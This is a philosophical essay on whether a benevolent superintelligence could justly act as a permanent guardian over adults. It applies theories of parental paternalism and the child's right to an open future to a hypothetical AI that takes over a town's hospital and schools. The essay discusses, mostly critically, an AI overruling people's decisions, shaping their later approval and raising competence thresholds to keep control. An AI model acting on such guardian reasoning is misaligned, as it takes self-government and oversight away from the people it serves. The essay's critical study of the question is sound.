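Dworkin justifies a parent's restrictions as "a wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" that they were wise. He calls this future-oriented consent, meaning that it depends on what the child will come to welcome. It also limits parents, because it doesn't justify a restriction when the parent has no reason to expect the child to approve of it later.

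Dworkin is wary of applying the idea to adults. Some philosophers had argued that adults, too, are ignorant and weak-willed, so forcing them only gives them what they would want if they were fully rational. He thinks this argument disguises the interference. For adults he prefers consent given beforehand. Odysseus ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas, and Dworkin thinks rational people might similarly agree to "social insurance policies" against their own dangerous and irreversible decisions. But they would require the authorities to prove the harm they meant to prevent, and to use the least restrictive way of preventing it, even at great expense.

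The superintelligence would have trouble meeting that last requirement. It could train the town's doctors, check every prescription and warn of every avoidable death while the town stayed in charge. If these measures saved 30 of the 35 lives, the superintelligence would have to show that taking over the hospital was the only way to save the other five, and that rational people would have agreed to the takeover beforehand.

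A superintelligence might instead rely on people's later approval to justify overruling them, as parents do. Some residents who voted for local control of their hospital would probably be grateful ten years later, when the superintelligence had saved someone they loved. But parents can rely on later approval because a child who can't judge at five whether her bedtime is sensible can do so by twenty-five. A permanent guardian would need its wards to be bad enough at judging who should run the hospital for it to overrule them, while still being good enough at judging the same question for their approval to count.

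The guardian could answer that results are easier to judge than methods, since patients who know no medicine can still tell when they have recovered. This is true, and it may justify a particular intervention. Holding back the man at the damaged bridge is easy to defend because he will be thankful as soon as he hears about the damage. But the townspeople already know the figures, so no missing fact will change their minds. If they later approve of the guardian's rule, they will have decided who should run the hospital, the very decision it said they were unfit to make.

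### When the guardian has shaped the ward

Another weakness of later approval, noted by David Archard and reported by Grill, is that it may justify itself, because the interference can help produce the sort of adult who approves of it. Different upbringings would produce different adults, each content with the upbringing they had.

Suppose the superintelligence runs the town's schools as well as its hospital. After sixty years, every resident has grown up hearing that human doctors were butchers, and nearly all approve of the superintelligence. They would have approved just as much if it had been careless and hidden the deaths, so their approval is very weak evidence that it has done well. Now suppose it had instead taught medicine, published its own mistakes, and left a neighbouring town to run a hospital that anyone could visit. The residents' approval would then be stronger evidence, because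 they had a real chance of reaching the opposite opinion.

Disregarding approval merely because the guardian influenced it would be too strict. Everyone gets their first values from somebody, and Noggle argues that a person with no starting values could only choose arbitrarily. Parents may supply those values, but they must not make a child unable to question or abandon them. Similarly, Grill is less troubled by later approval when the interference hasn't damaged the person's ability to decide. The guardian that taught medicine could perhaps pass this test, though it would also have to let the residents act on their disapproval.

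Schroeder's conclusion is much more favourable to guardians. He thinks parents may override a child's wishes partly because they help to create the person whose wishes will count. His example is Earl Woods, who introduced his son Tiger to golf before the age of two and kept him practising on days when he would rather have stopped. Schroeder suggests that if Tiger Woods now takes pride in those early years, then perhaps the practice was in keeping with who he really was. But he calls such parenting a bet, and supposes that a thousand other golfing fathers may lose it.

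On this account, permission to be paternalistic comes from a committed relationship in which one person expects to influence another for a long time. Parents have the most permission, grandparents and coaches have some, spouses occasionally have some, and strangers have none.

Of these theories, Schroeder's gives the parental reply the most support. He draws no sharp line between children and adults, and a superintelligence that cared for people from birth to death would influence them more than any coach could. He avoids giving governments the same permission by adding that the state is not, or should not be, in this kind of relationship with each citizen. A superintelligence could easily be in such a relationship with each person, so whether Schroeder's theory would let it overrule adults depends on whether it should be.

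There is good reason to think it shouldn't, because if influence brings permission, the guardian best able to remake people has the most permission to do so. This is tolerable in families because a parent's influence fades as the child grows up, and Schroeder says the parent's authority shrinks with it. A superintelligence's influence might keep growing. Schroeder also allows that shaping can be wrong for reasons unrelated to autonomy, as when parents groom a child to be happy with a low place in a racial or class hierarchy. People raised to be happy as permanent children could make much the same complaint, although it might never occur to them.

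### Children who won't grow up

Dying children are an exception to the claim that parents have authority over children because they are raising them to be independent adults. *Judges, the Withdrawal of Treatment from Dying or Disabled Infants, and Inequality-in-Dignity* (Keown, 2025) recounts the case of Charlie Gard, an infant with a rare genetic disease whom a London hospital was keeping alive on a ventilator in 2017. His doctors wanted to withdraw the ventilator, and his parents wanted to take him to New York for an experimental treatment. Someone had to decide for Charlie, and their right to do so did not depend on preparing him for adulthood.

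The case of Julianna Snow is a harder test than that of an infant, who has no settled wishes to overrule. Julianna was five and terminally ill, and her parents were prepared to let her refuse treatment. Bioethics Today's *Can a 5-year-old refuse treatment* argues that the parents were entitled to stop treatment but that the decision had to be theirs. Others may think her wishes deserved a great deal of weight. Still, it would be odd to give a five-year-old the final say because she won't live to be eighteen.

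The best argument against using such cases to defend permanent guardianship is that the child's present incapacity is what justifies the care. Julianna couldn't weigh what she was refusing, and that was true whatever her future held. This reason for overruling her doesn't apply to the townspeople, who can weigh what they are choosing.

Franklin-Hall's discussion of dying teenagers supports this reply. He says that a minimally competent adolescent with a very short life expectancy should be treated as an adult sooner than others of the same age. Parents can ask a healthy fifteen-year-old to wait to make her own decisions because she will be able to make them as an adult. A dying fifteen-year-old won't have that chance, so her competence ought to count now. Losing a future therefore weakens a guardian's authority over a capable fifteen-year-old but barely changes it over a five-year-old, who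 isn't yet competent. Competent adults whose guardian never meant to release them would be in the same position as the dying fifteen-year-old, because they too would have no later independence to wait for.

A defender of permanent childhood could argue that childhood is worth having for its own sake. Anca Gheaus is one of several philosophers who think that it has goods of its own. PLATO, for instance, praises children's openness to the mysteriousness of existence. *On the Complementarity of the Ages of Life* argues this against Schapiro, whose view seems to imply that it would be better to skip childhood and become an adult instantly. If skipping childhood seems like a loss, then childhood must do more than prepare people for adulthood, and perhaps people could live well without ever leaving it.

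*Saplings or Caterpillars* separates the question of whether being a child is good for the child from the question of whether children have the same moral status as adults. Wards of a superintelligence might have delightful lives and still lack the standing to decide anything important. Most of the pleasures of childhood are also open to adults who keep that standing. Freedom from responsibility is harder to combine with it, because somebody has to make the decisions, but an adult who wants a rest can hand decisions to someone else and later take them back. A child loses nothing by being carefree, because the child had no such authority to give up.

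A guardian must also help a ward develop if the ward can, even if the ward is incapable now. Schapiro holds that adults have to earn their authority by governing children better than instinct would, and that "benevolent but tyrannical or infantilizing" rule falls short. Parents could be blamed for keeping a healthy child helpless, though not for failing to raise a dying five-year-old to adulthood.

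The residents of the town that has forgotten how to run a hospital after thirty years of excellent care would lack a skill, like Schapiro's illiterate adult, but they could still decide to learn it. If the superintelligence cited their ignorance as its reason for staying, they could ask why it had let their last surgeons retire without training successors.

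## The child's right to an open future, applied to humanity

When the superintelligence let the town's last surgeons retire without successors, the strongest complaint may have belonged to the town's children, who grew up with nobody to teach them surgery. The surgeons may have been glad to stop, and their patients received better care afterward. In his 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future", the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg described a kind of right that would explain the children's complaint.

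### Rights held in trust

Feinberg sorted rights by who holds them. Only adults have the rights to vote, to choose a religion and to stay out all night. Adults and children share others, such as the right not to be assaulted. The remaining rights belong mainly to children, and Feinberg divided them into dependency rights and rights-in-trust. Dependency rights are claims to food, shelter, care and protection. Dependent adults have them too, as Darby (2013) notes in *The child’s right to an open future*. Rights-in-trust are adult rights that others must save for a child who can't use them yet.

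According to Feinberg, people can violate a right-in-trust "in advance". A two-month-old baby can't walk yet, but she has a right to walk down the public sidewalk, and anyone who cut off her legs now would violate that right. Feinberg calls all the rights-in-trust together the "right to an open future". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on children's rights points out that he meant them to protect the future adult's welfare as well as her freedom.

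The right to an open future permits some paternalism but also limits it. Darby quotes Feinberg's remark that respect for a child's future autonomy "often requires preventing his free choice now". Parents may therefore refuse a child a large tattoo, but Darby adds that this doesn't give them a right to impose one. Similarly, even if a guardian may stop its wards from closing off their own future, it may not close off that future itself.

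### Two years of Amish schooling

Feinberg was responding to *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, two years earlier than state law allowed. The Amish are a Christian farming community that keeps apart from much of modern life. The parents had shown that their beliefs were sincere and inseparable from their way of life, and that the vocational training they provided was adequate. Canopy Forum's *Yoder's Rumspringa* (2026) quotes the Court's view that "few other religious groups or sects" could have shown the same.

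A girl who leaves school at fourteen to work on the family farm may decide at twenty-five that she wants to be a doctor. No law stops her, but she lacks the schooling that medical training builds on and may never catch up. The decision that blocked her came eleven years earlier, when she was too young to choose her own career and had perhaps never thought of medicine. *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) quotes Feinberg's judgement that an education for only one way of life "forecloses irrevocably" a child's other options.

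Even so, Feinberg accepted the ruling. He agreed with Justice Byron White that two years of school made little difference to the children but might be crucial to the survival of the Amish. White said he would have seen the case differently if the parents had refused all schooling. Bandman finds Feinberg's position inconsistent and asks how many pupils who drop out for the ninth and tenth grades ever come back for the eleventh. Darby reports a similar complaint from the bioethicist Dena Davis, who thinks the Court ignored the children's interests.

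If Feinberg was right about the ruling, something important enough can override a right-in-trust, at least when the child loses little. A superintelligence could point to the lives it saves, which is probably a stronger reason than the survival of a sect, but it would also take away much more than two years of school.

### How open the future has to be

Feinberg gave two answers to the question of how many options a child is owed. In some passages he wanted children to reach adulthood with "as many open opportunities as possible", and in others he asked only that "certain key options" stay open. Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, calls these the strong and moderate interpretations. A weak interpretation would protect only the child's developing capacity to choose.

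The strong interpretation is hard to defend because every upbringing closes some futures. Feldman (2021), in *Vaccination and the Child’s Right to an Open Future*, describes a boy who has abundant opportunities but discovers ice hockey too late to reach the National Hockey League. Starting him earlier would have taken time from something else. The strong interpretation would also be very expensive. Adults' freedom of political speech includes publishing newspapers and broadcasting on television, and Millum points out that paying for everything of that sort would ruin parents.

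Millum offers a counterexample to the view that parents must avoid closing options but need not pay for them. A sect in Graeme's area admits only people baptised as infants. Its leader offers to baptise Graeme's baby daughter at home for free, and Graeme refuses. His daughter can never join the sect, but it seems implausible that he has violated her rights.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Claudia Mills argues in *The child's right to an open future?* (2003) that some options are morally base or otherwise without value, so having more options isn't necessarily better. This weakens one of the main attractions of Feinberg's idea. Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes the predicament of conscientious parents, who have to guide their children but are wary of imposing their own conception of a good life. Keeping options open seemed to solve this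 problem, but if parents have to judge which options are worth keeping, they must rely on their own values.

Most defenders settle for the moderate interpretation. In *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* (2006), Mianna Lotz replies to Mills that parents owe a child a range of "feasible and valuable options", together with skills such as critical reflection. Feldman borrows the idea of primary goods from the political philosopher John Rawls. These are things that are useful whatever people decide to do with their lives, so parents can provide them without knowing whether the child will become a farmer or a pianist. Parents must still judge what is valuable, but that judgement is fairly uncontroversial.

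Upbringing shapes what children later want, so it is hard to say that they choose freely. Feinberg called this the paradox of self-determination. He replied that a child has some part in shaping himself from the start, and contributes "in ever-increasing degree" as he grows. This may be the best anyone can hope for in a family. It also suggests a way to assess a superintelligence, because the people in its care should also have a growing share in shaping their own lives.

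### Whether there is such a right

Millum mainly objects that Feinberg never showed that the right exists. The example of the baby's legs is persuasive, but cutting them off would violate her bodily integrity now, and would be wrong even if she were never going to walk. It would also destroy a capacity, and losing the ability to walk is very different from losing access to some of the places she might have walked to.

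Millum also finds a more general argument in Feinberg's essay:

1. Adults have a right to make certain choices for themselves.
2. A child will probably become an adult with that right.
3. So it will be wrong, without a very strong reason, for others to make those choices for her then.
4. So it is wrong, without a very strong reason, for others to make them for her now.

In *No right to an open future*, Millum (2025) rejects the last step, arguing that respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh lets Bailu borrow his pen today, it makes no difference that he refused yesterday or would refuse if she asked tomorrow. A small child isn't yet autonomous, so she has no present decision to respect in this way. Millum concludes that there is no distinct right to an open future, and that any sound claims made in its name rest on the child's interests or on other,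 uncontroversial rights.

One reply is that autonomy rights are pointless without opportunities to use them. The right to own property does little for someone who will never have any property. Millum grants that this would lead to a sensible moderate position, but points out that it reverses Feinberg's argument. We would first have to know which options people are entitled to, and the right to an open future was supposed to determine that.

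Millum seems to be right about this, but Feinberg's side loses less than it seems to. The girl who wanted to be a doctor can still complain that her parents neglected her interest in an education. She has to explain why those two years mattered, because citing her right to an open future doesn't settle the question.

### Adults who already hold the rights

Millum's criticism gives even less support to a superintelligence that takes over from adults. Millum questions whether a child's future autonomy creates duties in the present, but the townspeople's claim doesn't depend on that. They are autonomous now and have already decided to run their own hospital.

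One can save a right only for somebody who can't yet use it, so a superintelligence that claims to be keeping adults' right to an open future safe for them is treating them as children. Suppose a bank takes a fifty-year-old's savings out of her account and puts them in trust until she is wiser. Even if the bank invests the money well and promises to return it next year, she can object that it was already hers to use.

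Feinberg permits restricting choices now for the sake of autonomy later, and the guardian could appeal to this because patients who die in the town's hospital will have no later choices. But adults may ordinarily take risks with their own future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that an adult may take up a sport that could leave her disabled, while a child may not make choices that would limit her as badly in adulthood. Its reasons include that childhood events can shape a whole life more or less irreversibly, and that a child may lack the experience to understand what she is choosing.

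The last reason gives the guardian its best argument, because no human has lived alongside a superintelligence. The townspeople may misjudge what they are turning down. But adults have always had to decide about things that were new to everyone, and the townspeople know the death rates of the hospital they are deciding about.

The guardian has a better case if some of the patients are children. Feldman argues that a child's right to an open future may include a right to vaccination, because an unvaccinated child runs a much higher risk of death or permanent disability. By the same reasoning, the town's sick children should probably have the superintelligence as their doctor, whatever their parents think. But this doesn't justify a general takeover. Darby reports that Feinberg and Davis both support courts that order blood transfusions for the children of Jehovah's Witnesses against their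 parents' beliefs. A court that orders a transfusion doesn't run the rest of the family's life or choose treatments for the parents.

### Children born under the guardian

Someone born after the takeover never had adult rights, so the superintelligence can't take them away from her. It may treat her exactly as a good parent would until she turns eighteen, but it then fails to give her the rights of an adult.

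The difference matters because a guardian could establish permanent minority without demoting anyone. Suppose it lets every current adult in the town keep the vote for life but gives it to nobody who comes of age later. None of the voters loses anything, and within a century or so there are no voters left. An objection based only on demotion would not apply here. Yet a young woman who is refused the vote at eighteen has a good complaint, even though she could never vote before.

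Losing adult status is harsher for the person it happens to than never gaining it, because she knows what she has lost, as a surgeon does when she is removed from the operating theatre. People who never become adults in this sense may be quite content. But the loss affects one set of adults once, while the failure to grant adult status affects every later generation. Eventually there may be nobody left who remembers being an adult and can tell the others what they are missing.

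The non-identity problem in philosophy could undermine the later generations' complaint. *Justice Unconceived* explains that which child a couple has depends on when they conceive, so almost any event can change who is later born. A takeover by a superintelligence would change when people met and had children, and after a few generations perhaps nobody alive would have existed without it. So a resident who is glad to be alive can't easily say that the takeover made her worse off.

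The puzzle affects complaints about the takeover more than complaints about what the guardian does afterwards. If the guardian refuses a thirty-year-old woman a vote today, it could give her one tomorrow without changing who she is. Her complaint also doesn't depend on Feinberg's idea that a right can be violated in advance, because she is already an autonomous adult and the guardian is overruling her present decision. That idea is useful mainly for complaints about what the guardian did during her childhood, such as closing the medical school.

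It also limits what living people may decide. Suppose the townspeople vote unanimously to give the superintelligence permanent control over themselves and their descendants. Even if they may give up their own authority, they hold their children's future authority in trust. The vote would do to those children roughly what the farm did to the girl who wanted to be a doctor, except that they would have no other community to move to.

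It is less clear how much the designers of a superintelligence owe to people who will live centuries from now. Floris (2026) argues that anyone who combines a morality of rights with longtermism, a view that gives great importance to the far future, must hold that distant future people already have rights, though weaker ones than people alive today. On that view, designers might put saving patients now ahead of the independence of people in 2500. The superintelligence couldn't use the same reasoning in 2500 to justify limiting those people's independence, because they would then be alive and their rights would have full strength.

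### Humanity as the child

The LessWrong essay's idea that civilization is what has to mature would make humanity itself the child.

Feinberg's scheme doesn't fit humanity well. Parents who restrict a six-year-old's choices do it partly for the adult she will be, and she later enjoys the freedom they protected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats child and adult as stages of one individual, though it allows that this is contentious. Generations are plainly different people, so those who lived under the restrictions would not be the ones who received the freedom.

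It still makes some sense to say that humanity, or a town, holds a right. Nobody runs a hospital alone, and a town can keep the right to run one for centuries while its residents come and go. But the town was running its own affairs before the superintelligence arrived. Likewise, if humanity as a whole holds the right to govern itself, it has been using that right for a long time, so a takeover would be another demotion.

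### A trust that never pays out

In an ordinary trust, a trustee looks after property for a beneficiary. The law limits how long many trusts may last, but a trustee can benefit someone without ever handing over the property. A disabled woman might live comfortably all her life on the income from shares that she never controls. A superintelligence could say that the trust it holds for humanity likewise provides health and comfort every day.

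This answer is fair for welfare, but it doesn't work for the right to decide. The woman can spend the income from shares that someone else manages. If someone else always casts her vote, however, all she gets is the benefit of any good policies that result, which is part of her welfare. A guardian that never releases its wards may therefore be an excellent trustee of their health, but it is keeping their authority rather than holding it in trust, because they will never receive it.

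A trust also needs terms and someone to enforce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises two questions about adults who exercise choices on a child's behalf: whether anyone can say clearly what the child would choose, and who apart from the child and the representative could hold the representative to it. In a family, the state is the obvious candidate, but there may be nobody who could do this with a superintelligence that no court can control. If the superintelligence promises only to release people when they are ready, without a date or any other definite condition, nobody could tell whether it had broken its promise.

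Bandman has a related worry about trustees, which is that they have so much discretion. Bandman prefers protectors who resemble night watchmen, guarding what belongs to other people without interfering with it. A superintelligence of this sort might protect the hospital from fires, fraud and epidemics while the townspeople ran it.

Another defence of the guardian is that humans could never become able to govern themselves. If that were true, a guardian that kept them for life would be no more at fault than the parents of a dying five-year-old who will never reach adulthood. Whether anyone should believe that a town of healthy adults could never govern itself depends on how much ability self-government requires.

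### Pleasant options and self-government

Suppose that after a century of the superintelligence's rule, the townspeople live to 150 in good health. They can enter any of a thousand careers, live anywhere, and join or leave any religion, but they can't make any public decisions. If an open future means having as many options as possible, theirs may be more open than anyone's in history, since the lack of self-government counts as only one missing option.

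The Amish case suggests what is wrong with this way of counting. A girl on the farm also has many choices, such as whom to marry and what to plant, but Feinberg worried that they all lie within one way of life that somebody else chose for her. Similarly, the townspeople's thousand careers all lie within an arrangement they can't change.

Self-government also makes people's other options more secure. If the superintelligence closes a town's music school, self-governing residents can vote to reopen it. If the residents are its wards, they can only ask, and however kindly it listens, they keep each of their options only as long as it agrees. This is a strong reason to count self-government among the "key options" that the moderate interpretation protects.

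A defender could use Mills's point in reply and argue that the option to run a hospital is worthless if 35 more people die there each year. *Beyond an Open Future* (Krutzinna, 2017) argues that the right to an open future captures only some of the risks to a child's welfare, and the same could be true of adults. Most people never run for office or sit on a hospital board. Many would probably give up powers they hardly use for a longer life, and it would be hard to call them irrational.

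But people who never use a power may still rely on having it. Someone who hasn't voted for twenty years might rely on her vote if the government closed her local hospital. And the town and the superintelligence disagree about the value of the option. If the superintelligence may discard any option it considers worthless, its wards' right to an open future won't protect them when they most need it.

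Perhaps wards wouldn't mind remaining children if everyone else did too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that being a child forever may suit Peter Pan, because he lives in a child's world, but that staying a child in our adult world would be quite different. A superintelligence could create a world like Peter Pan's, with no human adults for comparison. That would remove one reason for wanting to grow up, but the wards would still be unable to change anything they disliked.

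To keep self-government open, the town would also need more than a law allowing it: people trained in medicine and administration, records they could understand, and some practice in running things. A superintelligence could provide all this and still raise residents who had no interest in using it. Millum argues that Feinberg's right can't rule this out, because it derives from the rights of adults, which don't forbid others to influence what an adult wants. Brainwashing would be wrong because it damages the ability to think, but schools that truthfully praised the superintelligence's record might discourage nearly everyone from a medical career without brainwashing anybody.

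Lotz's version handles this better because it requires parents to develop a child's "deliberative independence" as well as provide options. A guardian that accepted that duty would have to teach children the case for running their own hospital, including the best arguments against the guardian, and keep the medical school open even when hardly anyone applied.

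## Should authority end when the ward is competent enough, or only when it equals the guardian?

Suppose the guardian does keep the medical school open, and the town's graduates become good surgeons. Someone still has to decide how good they must be before they can take over the hospital. They might have to reach a fixed standard or come close to the superintelligence's skill. Human parents rarely have to choose between these standards, because most children meet both within a few years of each other.

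### Two tests

Let *c* be the ward's competence to make a particular decision, and let *T* be the level of competence that the decision needs. On the sufficient view, the guardian's authority over that decision ends when

*c* ≥ *T*.

Now let *g* be the guardian's competence and *k* the largest gap between guardian and ward that people are willing to tolerate. On the comparative view, the guardian's authority ends when

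*g* − *c* < *k*.

The guardian's ability makes no difference to the first formula, and the difficulty of the decision makes no difference to the second.

The results can be far apart. Suppose, using invented numbers, that deciding whether to sign a two-year lease on a flat requires a competence of 50, and that the tolerated gap is 15.

| Ward | *c* | *g* | Sufficient view | Comparative view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
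| Teenager at 13 | 35 | 70 | Still a ward | Still a ward (gap 35) |
| Teenager at 16 | 52 | 70 | Free | Still a ward (gap 18) |
| Teenager at 19 | 60 | 70 | Free | Free (gap 10) |
| Adult under a superintelligence | 70 | 1,000 | Free | Still a ward (gap 930) |
| The same adult, twice as able | 140 | 1,000 | Free | Still a ward (gap 860) |

The two views give different answers for a couple of years in the family, but permanently for the adult. She could double her ability and still be far from the equality that would release her, and if the superintelligence's ability rose to 2,000 in the meantime, she would be further behind than when she started.

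The comparative view makes some sense if guardians exist to spare their wards harm. The gap then measures roughly what a ward loses by deciding for herself, and *k* is how much of that loss people will accept for the sake of her freedom. Defenders of the sufficient view must explain why a gap of 930 doesn't matter once the ward has reached 50. The best explanation is probably that guardianship makes up for an inability. A person at 70 doesn't have one, however capable the guardian is, just as a woman who can read her own lease can still read it after a brilliant lawyer moves in next door.

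The comparative view also gives strange results among humans. A sixteen-year-old at 52 whose parents are at 60 would be free, while her equally able friend, whose parents are at 95, would have to wait until she passed 80, and might never get there. If less able parents adopted the friend, she would be free immediately. A thirteen-year-old at 35 whose parents are at 45 would be free to sign leases she couldn't understand. Hardly anyone would accept this, so people seem to have something like *T* in mind when they think about children, though it is much harder to say where *T* lies.

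### Schrag's explorer

*The Child in the Moral Order* (Schrag, 1977) describes a society that a Flemish explorer named Sicnarf Garhcs supposedly found in the early 1700s. It has two classes, the T's, who are mostly strong, intelligent and well informed, and the D's, who are mostly weak and ignorant. Each household of T's feeds and protects its own D's, who must obey it and adopt its religion. The T's decide what the D's may do for enjoyment, sometimes changing the limits from day to day, and punish them on flimsy evidence without anything like a fair hearing. The T's told Garhcs that this was for the D's own good and that they would eventually let them go. In two months he saw them release only one D, who looked so much like a T that Garhcs took him for a freak.

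The explorer is Schrag, and the society he describes is everyone's own: T stands for Tluda and D for Dlihc, which are "adult" and "child" spelled backwards. Nearly every modern moral philosopher would condemn the society as he describes it, and the promise of release wouldn't change the verdict much.

Schrag uses the story to show how much philosophers rely on the distinction between children and adults without examining it. Writers who treat liberty as inviolable still accept that everyone should go without it for about the first quarter of life. Schrag doesn't conclude that parents should free their children.

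Schrag therefore looks for a difference that could justify this, one that sharply separates older people from younger ones, affects whether a person can live without a guardian, and appears near the age of majority, which he takes to be twenty-one. Walking and talking help people survive, but most children can do both by six. Puberty comes closer to the right age but has no clear connection to managing one's own affairs. Kant suggested the ability to support oneself, but that test would release a well-paid child model from guardianship and, taken strictly, would place many sick, elderly and unemployed adults under it.

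Rationality looks more promising. It is certainly relevant if it means understanding one's situation, weighing the alternatives and acting accordingly, but it develops gradually from infancy. Schrag compares this with daybreak. Nobody can name the minute when night becomes day, but the light changes far more between four and seven in the morning than in the hours that follow. He finds no similar period of rapid change in rationality around the age of twenty-one. The psychologist Jean Piaget defined mature reasoning more exactly, as a set of logical operations that he could test by asking people what affects the swing of a pendulum. But shrewd people can do well in life without these operations, some precocious children who have them couldn't look after themselves, and many adults may never acquire them. As the definition of rationality becomes more exact, it has less to do with whether someone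 needs a guardian.

Schrag's argument weakens the sufficient view less than it might seem to. Schrag was looking for a single line across a whole life, whereas *T* is the level of ability that one kind of decision needs. People can set a reasonable level even when ability grows smoothly. Driving tests have a pass mark, for example, although learners improve gradually. Schrag's argument does show that no natural break in ability determines the level, so whoever sets it could have set it higher.

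### Farsighted rulers

According to Schrag, opponents of paternalism face a dilemma. If they think choosing is valuable however foolish the choice, they should also let every child who can talk and give reasons choose, which would ruin millions of children. If they think freedom is valuable because people usually know best what will make them happy, then parents may overrule children, but anyone who knows better may also overrule adults.

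Schrag imagines farsighted people who can see that adults' choices about diet, natural resources and family planning are as shortsighted as a child's wish to skip school. They can predict that the adults will bitterly regret these choices in twenty years. Schrag adds that most adults might come to resemble today's children as civilization grows more complex.

Even if freedom is absolute above some threshold of experience, nobody can guarantee that most adults will always be above it. Schrag asks why freedom isn't absolute below the threshold too, and the only plausible answer is that inexperienced people are too likely to choose disastrously. If that is the reason, the threshold depends on how dangerous the world is, and in a more dangerous world it could be higher than most adults reach.

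Schrag nevertheless ends by defending a firm line between children and adults, though he would consider lowering it to fourteen or fifteen. He admits that a gradual view fits the facts of human development better, but he prefers the line because believing in it protects adults from paternalism. He argues that most adults are probably the best judges of their own interests. Even if some aren't, nobody could be relied on to act as a kind parent to them, since rulers lack the natural sympathy that parents have for their children. Judging by the past, he expects paternalistic rule to sink into "the vilest exploitation". He thinks letting adults choose for themselves is also risky, but far less so. He accepts that some readers may call the line a "noble lie", though one that everyone, including those who tell it, would believe for their own good.

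Suppose a superintelligence of the kind assumed here arrives. It is reliably benevolent, so it won't exploit anyone, and it makes better decisions than the townspeople, at least about hospitals. Letting it rule is now the safer gamble. Schrag wasn't thinking of such a guardian, but someone who accepted the line only for his reasons would have to give it up.

His argument still has force for people deciding whether to build a superintelligence. They can't assume that it will be benevolent, and the historical record that worried Schrag is part of their evidence. The line also protects people from one another. If everyone believed that a large enough gap in ability justifies ruling others, officials who think highly of themselves could use that belief to justify their own power. But neither point helps the townspeople against a guardian they know to be kind and skilled, so they need an objection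 that holds even if the guardian never fails them.

### Wikler and the enhanced majority

The philosopher Daniel Wikler's *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded* (1979) raises a problem similar to the one Schrag raised about children, but for adults with mild intellectual disabilities. The law has often stopped these adults from marrying, making contracts or managing their own money, usually on the grounds that they would harm themselves through bad decisions. If the majority may restrict them simply because it is more intelligent, then highly gifted people could restrict the majority for the same reason.

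Members of the majority reply that they are intelligent enough. Managing a bank account takes a certain amount of ability, and having more than that makes little difference. This is the sufficient view, and it seems to let the majority restrict people below the threshold without giving the gifted grounds to restrict the majority.

Wikler responds that the threshold depends partly on how a society arranges its affairs. Many people with mild disabilities could manage on their own if their society used simpler contracts and offered more help with them, while only the gifted could if contracts were much harder. So people of average ability are above the threshold partly because their society has set its tasks at a level that suits them.

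Thirty years later, Wikler applied this to a society in which most people have used biotechnology to become far more intelligent. In the chapter *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement*, he asks whether civil liberties presuppose "roughly equal mental ability". The enhanced majority would organise work, money and law to suit itself, and people of today's average intelligence would no longer be able to cope. The majority would then have the same grounds for restricting them that today's majority gives for restricting people with mild disabilities. Anyone who accepts those grounds today has to explain why they wouldn't also justify the enhanced majority's restrictions.

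One response is to conclude that the grounds for guardianship were never as good as people thought. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* questions the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing. It argues that limited guardianship, which covers only the decisions a person can't manage, can give people more freedom without removing the protection they need. An unenhanced minority would have reason to want the same treatment. But this would only reduce the harm, because the enhanced majority would still decide which tasks were too hard for everyone else.

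Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, is more hopeful about the minority's rights. Bognar imagines a decent liberal state that offers everybody safe genetic enhancement. Some citizens refuse it because they distrust scientists and the government, and over time their descendants fall far behind in health, intelligence and income. Bognar sees no reason why they couldn't keep the same political rights and civil liberties as everyone else. Many countries already have large differences in health without similar differences in rights. A state that treated the refusers as incompetent because they had ignored the evidence would be "impermissibly paternalistic" and would soon be coercing people.

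This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a gap in ability is enough to cancel someone's rights. But Bognar adds the condition that people can take part in social and political life, and Wikler worries that the enhanced could make this too hard for the unenhanced. Bognar also acknowledges that critics may expect equal rights to break down in practice, because the enhanced would come to dominate everyone else.

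### When the threshold moves

In Wikler's example a majority raises the threshold, but a superintelligence could raise it alone. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (Douglas, 2015) describes a close parallel involving "superenhanced" beings. Adults exclude children from voting and set up democratic institutions that some cognitively disabled people can't understand, and most people think they are entitled to. If superenhanced beings could cooperate in far more sophisticated ways, they might be equally entitled to introduce arrangements that ordinary adults couldn't follow. Ordinary adults would then be easier to exclude even though they hadn't changed, and Douglas suggests that this might itself harm them.

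Suppose that running the town's hospital requires a competence (*T*) of 50 and the townspeople's competence (*c*) is 70. The superintelligence then introduces treatments that interact in thousands of ways. Supervising them requires a competence of 300, so *T* rises while *c* stays at 70. The townspeople are no longer competent enough, even on the sufficient view, and the superintelligence never had to compare them with itself. If a guardian can raise *T* whenever it likes, the sufficient view protects its wards no better than the comparative view does.

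The new treatments may cure people, and it would be odd to forbid cures because they are complicated. This counts against the otherwise attractive rule that a guardian may not cite an incapacity that it caused. Douglas points out that enhancement could benefit people who stay unenhanced, for instance by speeding up science, and that most of us are glad our ancestors developed writing and schools even though these did some harm. Writing presumably raised *T* too, since an adult who couldn't read would have managed well in a village where nobody could, but would struggle with a modern lease.

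Running a hospital full of the new treatments may need a competence of 300, but choosing between that hospital and a simpler one needs much less. The townspeople have to understand that more of them will die in the simpler hospital, but that it's the only one they can run themselves. They can understand that at 70. So even if *T* rises for running the hospital, it needn't rise nearly as much for choosing who runs it and on what terms.

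This reply works only because the options come down to a few facts that the townspeople can grasp and trust. If the superintelligence were redesigning medicine, farming, money and law together, perhaps nobody could explain the options in plain terms, and the choice itself would then be too hard. A guardian that wanted its wards to keep choosing would have to keep the options understandable, which might mean giving up some improvements.

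### Low competence and a large gap

The political philosopher David Estlund combines the two tests. *Epistocratic Paternalism* compares epistocracy, roughly political rule by the wise, with paternalism towards an individual. Estlund argues that knowing better isn't enough to justify taking charge in either case, but that the ban on taking charge probably isn't absolute. Taking charge is plausibly justified when one person's competence is low enough and the other "would do enough better by taking over". He thinks this may partly explain why others are allowed to govern children in ways they aren't allowed to govern adults.

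Written with the same letters, authority would be justified only when

*c* < *T* and *g* − *c* ≥ *k*.

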